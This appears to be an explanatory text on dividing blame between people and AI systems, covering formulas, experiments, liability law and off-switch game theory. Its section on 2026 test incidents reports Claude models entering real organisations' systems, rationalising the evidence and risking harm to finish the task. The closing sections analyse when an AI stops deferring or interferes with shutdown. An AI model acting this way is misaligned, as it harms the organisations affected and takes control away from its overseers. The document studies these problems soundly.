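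One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water level, so the operators relied on an indirect reading that wrongly indicated there was plenty, and they shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Early news reports still focused on "human error", and one mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that they took most of the blame for a failure that designers, managers and regulators had helped to cause.

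The experiments support part of this idea. Awad and colleagues found that when both drivers failed, participants were more lenient towards a machine that shared control with a person. The lending experiments found a similar shift of blame towards the person when nobody knew who had made the mistake.

People blamed the machine when it alone had made the mistake, so they do not simply blame whoever is nearest. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026), a survey of fire service staff, cites research by Zhai and colleagues in which people put less responsibility on humans as vehicles became more automated, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. It also cites a study by Li and colleagues, whose participants put more responsibility on manufacturers and the government when an autonomous vehicle crashed than when a human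 driver did.

People seem to assign blame according to how much control they think someone had. When they overestimate an operator's control, the operator can become a moral crumple zone, taking more blame than their actual control warrants. The operators at Three Mile Island appeared to be in charge because they were sitting at the controls, and newspaper readers couldn't see how little the operators could learn from the instruments. Experiments that use short scenarios cannot reproduce this well, because participants get all the relevant facts at once. After a real accident, companies, officials and reporters influence which facts the public learns first.

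### Dividing a bad loan by formula

To use a formula, people must state assumptions that they leave unspoken when they judge by intuition. Suppose the bank pays out a bad loan if the AI system errs and at least one of two reviewers wrongly signs off. On one file, the AI system and both reviewers fail.

The Shapley value, which appeared earlier as a way to divide gains, can also divide blame. For each order in which the three failures could happen, the party whose failure completes the set needed for the bad loan takes all the blame, and each party's share is its average over the six orders:

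| Order of failures | Failure that completes the set |
|---|---|
| System, reviewer 1, reviewer 2 | Reviewer 1 |
| System, reviewer 2, reviewer 1 | Reviewer 2 |
| Reviewer 1, system, reviewer 2 | System |
| Reviewer 1, reviewer 2, system | System |
| Reviewer 2, system, reviewer 1 | System |
| Reviewer 2, reviewer 1, system | System |

The system completes the set in four of the six orders, so its share is 2/3. Each reviewer completes it in one, for a share of 1/6. For *n* parties, the general formula is

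*φ*ᵢ = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! · [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum covers every group *S* that does not include party *i*, and |*S*| is the number of parties in the group. The value *v*(*S*) is 1 if that group's failures alone would be enough to cause the bad loan, and 0 otherwise.

In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a different measure, the *degree of responsibility*. A failure is critical if the loss would not have happened without it. For a failure that contributed without being critical, one counts the smallest number of other changes that would have made it critical. If that number is *k*, the degree of responsibility is

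1 / (*k* + 1)

The AI system's failure was already critical, because the bank would not have paid without it, so its *k* is 0 and its degree of responsibility is 1. Reviewer 1's signature was not critical, because reviewer 2 had also signed. It would have been critical if reviewer 2 had refused, so its *k* is 1 and its degree is 1/2. The same applies to reviewer 2's signature.

The measures give different results because they measure different things. The Shapley value splits a fixed total of 1, so one party's share can rise only if another's falls. The degree of responsibility measures how close each party came to being decisive, and the three degrees here add up to 2. Even when scaled to add up to 1, they become 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which differ from the Shapley shares. On a loss of £240,000, each reviewer's share would be £40,000 under the Shapley value and £60,000 under the scaled degrees.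 Courts apply their own rules when they divide damages.

Both measures are also sensitive to details that have nothing to do with how carefully a reviewer worked. In every row of the next table, reviewer 1 signs the same bad file without reading it:

| Situation | Shapley value: system, reviewer 1 | Degree of responsibility: system, reviewer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One of two signatures is enough, and both reviewers sign | 2/3, 1/6 | 1, 1/2 |
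| One of two signatures is enough, and only reviewer 1 signs | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Both signatures are necessary, and both reviewers sign | 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1 |
| One of ten signatures is enough, and all ten reviewers sign | 10/11, 1/110 | 1, 1/10 |

A careless colleague therefore reduces reviewer 1's share, and nine careless colleagues almost eliminate it. A reviewer who knew this would have less reason to read the accounts, so using either formula to set penalties could encourage diffusion of responsibility. The shares also depend on how the parties are grouped. If the bank treats its two reviewers as a single department, the Shapley value assigns half the blame each to the system and the department, whereas the two reviewers counted separately had only a third between them.

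Both measures cover only causal responsibility, not fault, so a reviewer fooled by a perfect forgery gets the same number as one who never opened the file. Somebody still has to decide who is accountable for the AI system's two-thirds share.

### Adding what each party could have known

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame. Their degree of blame is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that a party considered possible before acting. Suppose reviewer 1 believes that the system errs on 8% of files, and that reviewer 2 signs without reading half the time and otherwise catches every error. If the system errs, reviewer 1's careless signature has a degree of responsibility of 1 if reviewer 2 refuses to sign and 1/2 if reviewer 2 signs too. Reviewer 1's degree of blame is therefore

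0.08 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.06

A reviewer who believed the system never erred would have a degree of blame of zero, so judging people by their own beliefs favours the overconfident. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also takes an agent's beliefs into account, combining a model of what causes what with a description of what the agent thinks could happen. The same problem arises if the agent formed those beliefs carelessly.

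Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead use the knowledge that each party ought to have. They study arrangements in which an AI system decides when it is confident and asks a person when it is not. To judge such an arrangement as a whole, they compare its error rate with that of an alternative:

*δ* = max(0, error rate of the chosen arrangement − error rate of the alternative)

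They then reduce the result if the chosen arrangement saves money. In the earlier routing example, the officer alone made mistakes on 15% of files and the perfectly sorted split on 9.4%. Choosing the split over the officer gives a *δ* of 0, so the bank is not to blame for adopting the split, although some bad loans would not have happened without it. Choosing the officer over the split gives a *δ* of 0.056.

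To divide blame for a single error, Qi and colleagues look at whether a person deciding alone would also have got the case wrong, and whether the AI system asked for help. They tested this on a system for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, with a weaker program as the AI system and a stronger one in place of the doctor.

| Would the "doctor" alone have erred? | Did the AI system ask for help? | Who is responsible | Errors |
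|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for asking | 73 |
| Yes | No | The AI system and whoever designed the rule for asking | 83 |
| Yes | Yes | The person | 2 |

The person is responsible for only 2 of the 158 errors. In 83 cases, asking for help would have changed nothing, so the failure to ask did not cause the error. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI system and the designers responsible, because a system should always consider whether a person might help. This standard is closer to role responsibility than to causal responsibility.

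The last row is harder to defend because it makes the person responsible for mistakes they could not have avoided, which conflicts with the usual conditions for blame. The method also depends on knowing what the person would have decided. The researchers could learn this by running the stronger program on every image. The bank can't do the same with an officer who never saw the file, though it could test the officer on a sample of old files with the outcomes removed.

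### A model of how people judge

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg tried to predict the shares of blame that people assign, rather than calculate the correct shares. In their experiment, a person named Jane and an AI system shared the driving on a simulated trip to work. Jane knew which roads were closed, the AI system had information on where traffic was heavy, and neither had information on accidents. When the AI system prompted her partway through, Jane decided who should drive the rest of the way.

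Fifty participants watched 16 trips that all ended with Jane arriving late, and rated her responsibility and the AI system's separately from 0 to 100. The model predicts Jane's rating from two quantities. One is the probability *P* that she would have arrived on time if she had made the opposite choice. The other is *π*, how likely she was to make that opposite choice given what she knew. For example, if Jane knew that a road closure lay ahead and still let the AI system drive, taking the wheel would have been the expected choice and *π* would be high. Her predicted responsibility is

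*r* = *α*₁ + *α*₂*π* + *α*₃*P* + *α*₄*πP*

where the researchers chose the weights *α* to fit the participants' ratings.

Across the 16 trips, these predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with Jane's average rating, compared with 0.38 for predictions based only on how long she drove. Driving time alone was the better predictor for the AI system, with a correlation of 0.96 with its ratings, compared with 0.64 for a model based on what would have happened without the system's help. Participants seem to have judged Jane by the choice she could have made and the AI system by how much of the driving it did.

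Participants differed widely, which the averages don't show. Driving time was the best predictor of ratings of Jane for 21 of the 50 participants, and the full model was best for only 3. The experiment also included pairs of trips that differed only in whether Jane's other choice would have succeeded. Participants rated her about 6.5 points more responsible when it would have, but the uncertainty range ran from −0.8 to 13.8, so the true effect could be zero. A bank that divided blame using this model would match its staff's average opinion but disagree with many of them.

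All these methods depend on decisions that the bank would have to make before it could calculate anything:

| Method | What must be settled first |
|---|---|
| Shapley value | The parties, what counts as a failure by each, and the result of every combination of failures (8 for three parties, 1,024 for ten) |
| Degree of responsibility | What depends on what, and what counts as a single change |
| Qi and colleagues | The alternative arrangement, when the AI system should ask for help, and how to find out what a person would have decided |
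| Tsirtsis and colleagues | What each party wants and knows, how it is likely to act, and a set of human ratings to fit |

If the bank settles these matters before lending and a loss occurs, the parties can dispute only the facts. If it waits until after the loss, each party has a reason to argue for the description that gives it the smallest share of the blame.

### The 2026 test incidents

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered the computer systems of real organisations during security tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an outside partner had built the tests, which asked a model to find hidden information in a fictional setting. The model's instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could search.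 Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment did have internet access, and neither company knew.

The three models in the July report responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that everything was simulated. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it carried on in most later reruns from points in the same test.

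Anthropic's explanation changed over the following weeks. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both the company's operational security and the models' behaviour. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found that the models had tended to misread evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete their task. It also acknowledged that the July report had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed.

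These explanations lead to different shares of blame. The table simplifies the incidents to three possible failures: Anthropic didn't check the connection, its partner didn't check it either, and the model continued despite signs that its target was real.

| Description of the failure | Shapley value: Anthropic, partner, model | Degree of responsibility: Anthropic, partner, model |
|---|---|---|
| Either company's check would have prevented the entry, and the model's conduct doesn't count as a failure | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, not counted |
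| Either company's check would have prevented the entry, and the model's conduct counts | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Either company's lapse was enough to leave the connection open, and the model's conduct counts | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1 |

The first row is close to Anthropic's view in July. The second row fits the later reports better, because Anthropic listed precautions on both sides that could have prevented the incidents. The third row has the same structure as the bad loan. On the usual view, the model cannot pay or deserve blame, so its share probably belongs to Anthropic, which trained it. Anthropic would then bear two-thirds of the blame in the second row. But if Anthropic and its model count as one party from the start, Anthropic and the partner each bear half.

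The organisations that the models entered also had weak defences. If those count as a failure, each one-third share in the second row becomes a quarter, and the victims share the blame. The formula has no rule for excluding them, so somebody has to decide whose conduct can count as a failure.

Blame also depends on what each party could have known. The false instructions are a reason to blame the models less. But other copies of Mythos 5 were much more likely to recognise a real system when Anthropic showed them individual results from the incident without the earlier context, so the evidence was clear enough for the same model to interpret correctly. When the researchers edited the record to make the real setting clearer, Mythos 5 still behaved in much the same way, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

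Here, the result of Qi and colleagues' measure depends on which alternative model is used for comparison. In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Its *δ* is about 0.5 when compared with the newer models, and 0.8 when compared with a model that never takes such an action. Anthropic cautioned that such simulations may not predict behaviour in real settings.

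On the single incident, the July report noted that a human participant would probably have realised, from the lengths to which Mythos 5 went, that this was no longer just a test. Under Qi and colleagues' scheme, the error was therefore avoidable, and responsibility falls on the model and on whoever decided when it should stop and ask. In the fourth incident, responsibility seems to lie more with the people who designed the test, because an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

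No operator was monitoring the runs in real time, so nobody could become a moral crumple zone. In July Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is close to what Kiener means by taking responsibility. But the facts behind every row of the table come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how the blame is divided. It has since agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to the records, and to let employees share confidential information with METR.

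## Whom does the law hold responsible, and is that settled beforehand?

Before any harm occurs, legislators can name the party who must act or pay, or they can set a general test, such as reasonable care, for a court to apply afterwards. Lawyers call the first a *rule*, such as a speed limit, and the second a *standard*, such as a ban on careless driving. The choice affects how carefully people act long before any case reaches a court.

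### Who takes care under each approach

Suppose a carmaker can fit a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road while its driver-assistance system is on. The camera costs $150 per car and lowers expected losses from crashes from $900 per car to $600, so it is worth fitting. Whether the carmaker fits it depends on who pays for the crashes:

| Who pays | Carmaker's cost without camera | Carmaker's cost with camera | Does it fit the camera? |
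|---|---|---|---|
| Carmaker pays for every crash | $900 | $750 | Yes |
| Driver pays for every crash | $0 | $150 | No |
| Court gives the carmaker a third of the losses, but only if there is no camera | $300 | $150 | Yes |
| Court gives the carmaker a third of the losses either way | $300 | $350 | No |

Under the first rule, the carmaker fits the camera, but the driver has less financial reason to stay alert. Under the second, the driver has more reason to stay alert, but the carmaker leaves the camera out unless buyers will pay $150 for it, and they may not if it mostly protects strangers. The standard in the third row does better because the carmaker fits the camera and the driver, who bears the remaining losses, still has a reason to watch the road. But this works only if courts can tell careful carmakers from careless ones. In the last row they can't, and the carmaker saves money by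 leaving the camera out.

The same trade-off applies when an organisation, which EU law calls a *deployer*, uses a system someone else built. If the vendor had to pay for every bad loan its system scored highly, the bank would have less reason to make its officers read the accounts. But the vendor would lose little from poor scores if the bank had to pay and kept buying from it anyway.

### Statutes that settle part of the question

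The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, assigns duties in advance. Developers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that breaks these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

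The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. Even in full force, the Act would barely help the importer's sister. It covers systems that score the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies, so it would not cover the importer's score of 84. Its fines also go to public authorities rather than victims. A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to sue, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

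The EU's new Product Liability Directive does provide compensation. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The maker of a defective product must pay for any death, injury or damage to private property the defect causes, even if the maker was not careless. The victim normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. However, a court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence, or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely.

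The Directive sets a rule about who pays, but the rule depends on a standard for what counts as defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public may expect, and a court has to decide what that means for a program that nobody fully understands. The Directive also excludes purely financial losses, so the sister could not use it to recover her savings and would have to bring an ordinary negligence claim over the officer's false assurance.

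California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with others. A Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument about autonomy in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay. AB 316 settles in advance that such an argument fails in California, but not how to divide responsibility between a developer and a deployer who blame each other.

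The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes furthest in naming who is responsible. Before the government authorises a car to drive itself, a company must accept responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for how the car drives, but is still responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals the person to take over, the immunity lasts until they have had enough time to respond. Under a 2018 Act, the car's insurer compensates victims first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, so victims don't have to wait while the companies argue. The government planned to have the full scheme under the 2024 Act operating in the second half of 2027.

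This scheme depends on a clear boundary between cars that drive themselves and cars that assist a driver. In a car that only assists, the person at the wheel remains the driver, and the old questions about shared fault still apply.

### Dividing fault afterwards: Benavides v. Tesla

In April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but required the driver to watch the road. McGee pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 mph, then dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, pushing it into two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, earlier Autopilot cases had not involved a victim outside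 the car. Such a victim would usually not have accepted the carmaker's terms of use or read its warnings.

The plaintiffs argued that Autopilot was defective in three ways: drivers could use it on roads it was not designed for, it did too little to keep them attentive, and it did not brake for obstacles outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers properly.

Much of the evidence appears in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), the ruling that sent the case to trial. The owner's manual said that automatic steering was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla let drivers turn it on along two-lane county roads like this one. In the three months McGee had owned the car, it had recorded 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he often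 pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla had this record but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. Just before the crash, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but did not warn him about them or brake.

McGee admitted that watching the road was his job and that he could have avoided the crash. Judge Beth Bloom held that this did not make him the only cause, because Florida law allows an injury to have several causes and does not require each to be the main one. She also rejected Tesla's argument that it had no duty to warn drivers because the danger of driving while distracted is obvious. In her view, the relevant danger was relying on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's own surveys had found that many consumers thought the name meant the car could drive itself.

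In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. It wrote that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, overriding the cruise control. Tesla also warned that any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others, so manufacturers would remove such features if they were held liable for those few.

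The claim about other cars is a better answer to the braking argument than the other two claims, since Tesla could have kept Autopilot off county roads without better brakes. Causation is a harder problem for the plaintiffs. One of their experts accepted that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and both accepted that disabling Autopilot on that road would not have stopped him from accelerating. Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to rule out these possibilities with certainty to reach a jury. There was enough evidence that Autopilot had made drivers complacent, and that McGee would probably have paid more attention with a better design.

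In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million. Florida generally makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla's part was about $43 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled. Under the new EU Directive, by contrast, a manufacturer can't reduce what it owes a victim because someone else also contributed to the harm. On the same facts, it would owe the victims' full losses and would then have to pursue the driver for his share.

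The punitive award shows that a legal standard can settle little beforehand. A Florida jury can award punitive damages against a carmaker only if it finds a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. In February 2025 a state appeals court rejected punitive damages in *Tesla v. Banner*, another Autopilot case, partly because the system was state of the art and met industry standards. Four months later, Bloom allowed the Benavides jury to consider them. She cited evidence that federal crash investigators had recommended limiting such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and that Tesla could have done so but didn't. Tesla replied that the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same. Its lawyers could not have predicted from *Banner* that the jury would award $200 million in punitive damages under the same state's law.

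Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla's appeal to the federal Eleventh Circuit is pending. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief from the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, who want the court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages. Applying the limits that Tesla has proposed gives very different totals:

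| Possible result | Compensation from Tesla | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | $43 million | $200 million | $243 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensation | $43 million | $128 million | $170 million |
| Punitive damages capped at the same amount as compensation | $43 million | $43 million | $85 million |
| The same cap, with the victims' total losses cut to $69 million | $23 million | $23 million | $46 million |
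| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

(Each figure is rounded separately.)

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no legal basis, noting that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The jury's finding is a weak reason on its own, because punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a company can behave very badly while causing less than half of a loss.

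The case's effect on incentives is unclear. Fortune (2025) reported that carmakers developing self-driving features feared massive liability even when drivers were reckless. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*, Tesla settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits after the verdict. Settlements compensate victims, but other manufacturers can't learn from them which design would have been safe enough. California's regulator obtained a more specific change. It threatened to suspend Tesla's sales licence for 30 days over misleading marketing, and Bloomberg Government's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026) reports that the company stopped using the Autopilot name in the state. Florida legislators considered a bill that would have reduced some of the uncertainty by limiting manufacturers' liability, but it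 died in committee in March 2026.

### Treating an AI system as an agent

The common law already has rules for people who act on behalf of others. An *agency relationship* arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The agent then owes the principal loyalty and must stay within the authority the principal has granted. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) applies these rules, together with the economic theory of principals and agents, to AI systems.

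Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent may use any website, when it must report back or ask for consent, and whether it can pass work to other agents. Agency law has answers for human agents. One is that an agent should interpret its instructions as the principal would reasonably want. These answers would be useful for filling gaps in an incomplete contract with a vendor.

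Contract law can treat software as a means of acting for its user without settling whether the software is an agent. Most US states have adopted a uniform law from 1999 under which automated systems can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If a bank's system sends a borrower a loan offer and the borrower accepts, the bank will usually have trouble getting out of the deal on the grounds that no officer read the offer.

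The analogy is weaker when an agent harms an outsider. Vicarious liability makes an employer liable for an employee's wrong, but an AI system has no legal duties and so cannot commit a legal wrong. A court could find that the bank was careless in choosing or supervising the system, but the sister would then have to prove the bank's own fault. To avoid this problem, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin have suggested judging the conduct of AI systems by objective standards, as if a reasonable person had acted, and holding the people and companies behind them responsible.

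Kolt also argues that the usual ways of controlling agents may not work well on AI agents. A principal can offer a human agent a bonus, watch their work, and sue or dismiss them if they are disloyal. An AI system doesn't need an income, may make decisions that nobody can interpret, and can act faster and on a larger scale than a supervisor can follow. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents more visible and clarify who is liable for them.

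It is also hard to decide who the principal is. The bank gives the system its instructions, but the vendor trained it and may change its behaviour with an update. Agency law requires a human agent who serves two principals to disclose the conflict, but a scoring program cannot do so if its vendor has chosen not to mention it.

### Is it enough to name one accountable person?

A simpler proposal is to name one person who answers for everything a hybrid team does. Victims would know whom to question, and nobody could assume a colleague was checking. Naming a safety lead helped the AI teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested, but that lead could also change any file.

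A named person without such power may be unable to prevent harm. The loan officer has time for only eight careful decisions a day, so if the bank sends 40 files, four in five will not get a proper reading. A larger penalty for missed errors might change which eight they choose, but it would not give them time to read more. They could protect themselves by refusing every doubtful loan, but they would then turn away sound borrowers. Otherwise they become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for whoever set the workload.

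The bank could instead name the manager who decides how many files each officer receives. The manager has the power to prevent the problem, which the officer lacks, but knows less about any particular loan. The AI Act requires overseers to have competence, training and authority, which is meant to keep knowledge and power in the same person, but it doesn't specify how many cases one person may oversee.

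*Benavides* shows a different weakness, because telling the driver beforehand that he was responsible did not prevent the crash. Industry guidance, the owner's manual and an on-screen message all told McGee that he was responsible for the car, and he understood this. He could have prevented the crash by looking up. Tesla had a record of his inattention and could have restricted his use of Autopilot, but it would have had less reason to do so if the law had made the driver solely accountable. Autopilot switched itself off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car, at its recorded speed, was roughly 45 metres from the point of impact. Under the UK's rule on handovers, which applies to cars authorised to drive themselves, such a short warning would probably not make the person in the driving seat responsible again.

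British banking rules already combine naming a responsible person in advance with judging fault afterwards. Since 2016, each senior manager has had a written statement of the areas they are responsible for. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The bank also remains liable. A manager in charge of the loan desk would know beforehand that they must answer for it, but might not learn until after a failure whether giving officers 40 files a day had been reasonable.

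## How can a person and an AI system built to help come into conflict?

Members of a hybrid team can have different objectives even when a named person is responsible for the team's failures. Developers usually build AI systems to help their users, so conflict between a system and its user needs explaining. We can start with a model in which both have exactly the same objective, then see which assumptions must fail before they come into conflict.

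### One payoff that only the human knows

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way for an AI system to work out what people want by watching what they do. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out two flaws in it. A robot that adopted the goals it observed might want coffee for itself instead of wanting to bring it to people. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, but someone who makes coffee efficiently doesn't show the robot where the spare supplies are.

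In the cooperative version, a human and a robot (which can be any AI system) play a common-payoff game, in which both receive the human's reward. This reward depends on a number *θ* that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of *θ* and revises these probabilities as it watches the human.

In one example, the human values each paperclip at *θ* and each staple at 1 − *θ*. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 of one item or 50 of both. Suppose *θ* is 0.52. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot would infer a stronger preference than the human has and make 90 more paperclips, for a total value of 92 × 0.52 = 47.84. If the human instead makes one of each, which is worth 1, the robot can infer that the two items are about equally valuable and make 50 of both,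 for a total value of 51.

The human therefore gains by teaching and the robot by learning, although nobody rewards either activity separately. The robot would also gain from asking questions, because a better estimate of *θ* raises the payoff they share. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve such games and saw the same teaching behaviour in larger games.

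The robot has no desires that compete with the person's, unlike the employees in standard principal-agent models, so any misalignment comes from information it lacks.

### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal may have a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it has no survival instinct, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. In the paper's model, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off.

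Suppose an AI agent at the bank is considering sending a stern letter to every late-paying borrower. The manager would value the result at +10 or −10, depending on how much they mind upsetting customers. The agent believes the probability of +10 is 0.6. Let *ε* be the probability that the manager makes the wrong decision.

| Agent's choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Send the letter at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
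| Defer to a manager who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Defer to a manager who errs with probability *ε* | 0.6(1 − *ε*) × 10 − 0.4*ε* × 10 = 6 − 10*ε* |

The agent does better by deferring as long as *ε* is below 0.4, because the manager's decision depends on what the letter is really worth. If the agent were switched off at random, it would get, on average, 2 multiplied by the chance of being left on, which can never exceed the 2 it gets by acting at once.

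If the agent's confidence that the letter is a good idea is *p*, and *p* is at least one half, deferring yields 10(*p* − *ε*) and acting yields 10(2*p* − 1). With equal stakes, the agent should therefore defer when *ε*, the manager's chance of being wrong, is less than 1 − *p*, the agent's own chance of being wrong.

| Agent's confidence | Act at once | Defer to a manager who errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
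|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |

An AI system is sometimes right not to defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also warn designers against making systems as uncertain as possible about what people want, since a system with no idea what people want can do little to help them. But *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot with no uncertainty will interfere with its off switch when it faces an imperfectly rational human.

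### When a helpful system stops deferring

When the stakes are unequal, even a small rate of human error can stop an AI assistant from deferring. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. By the assistant's estimate, the hotel's value to the client is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a client who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. If the answer is misleading with probability *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*. An error rate of just over 1.2% is enough to make the assistant book without asking, because missing a good hotel loses 45 on average, while booking a bad one loses only 5. Clients could easily exceed that rate by mishearing, lying or not knowing what they want.

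One reply is that such an assistant is right to go ahead. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that if people sometimes give bad orders, a robot that infers what they want and acts on it can do better than one that obeys every order. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the assistant's initial beliefs are reasonable. Making the assistant uncertain about the reward was supposed to spare designers from having to specify the exact reward, but if safety depends on the right initial beliefs instead, they still have a similarly hard task.

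Milli and colleagues' own results support this concern. In their simulations, robots whose model left out something the human cared about obeyed less than they should have, whereas robots whose model included irrelevant factors obeyed more. They recommend designs that err on the side of obedience. Neth also doubts that every AI system would value information. For example, a system designed to give extra weight to the worst case might avoid evidence that could mislead it.

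A programming error can remove an AI system's incentive to obey an order to stop. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a safe plan is worth 1 and a risky plan is worth 2 − 52*θ*, where *θ* is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the system calculate 2 + 52*θ* instead. It then rates the risky plan above the safe one whatever *θ* is, so it ignores an order to stop. In half of those cases *θ* is 1 and people lose 50, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. Carey proposes a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the system and is simple enough for engineers to verify. With the module, people can earn 0.9 on average. But this works only if the faulty system can't avoid the situations in which the module operates.

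A system can also have a good reason not to ask if it knows things that people don't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant has a program for deleting some files. The user knows whether their computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely:

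| | Program for old system | Program for new system |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | 3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | 5 |

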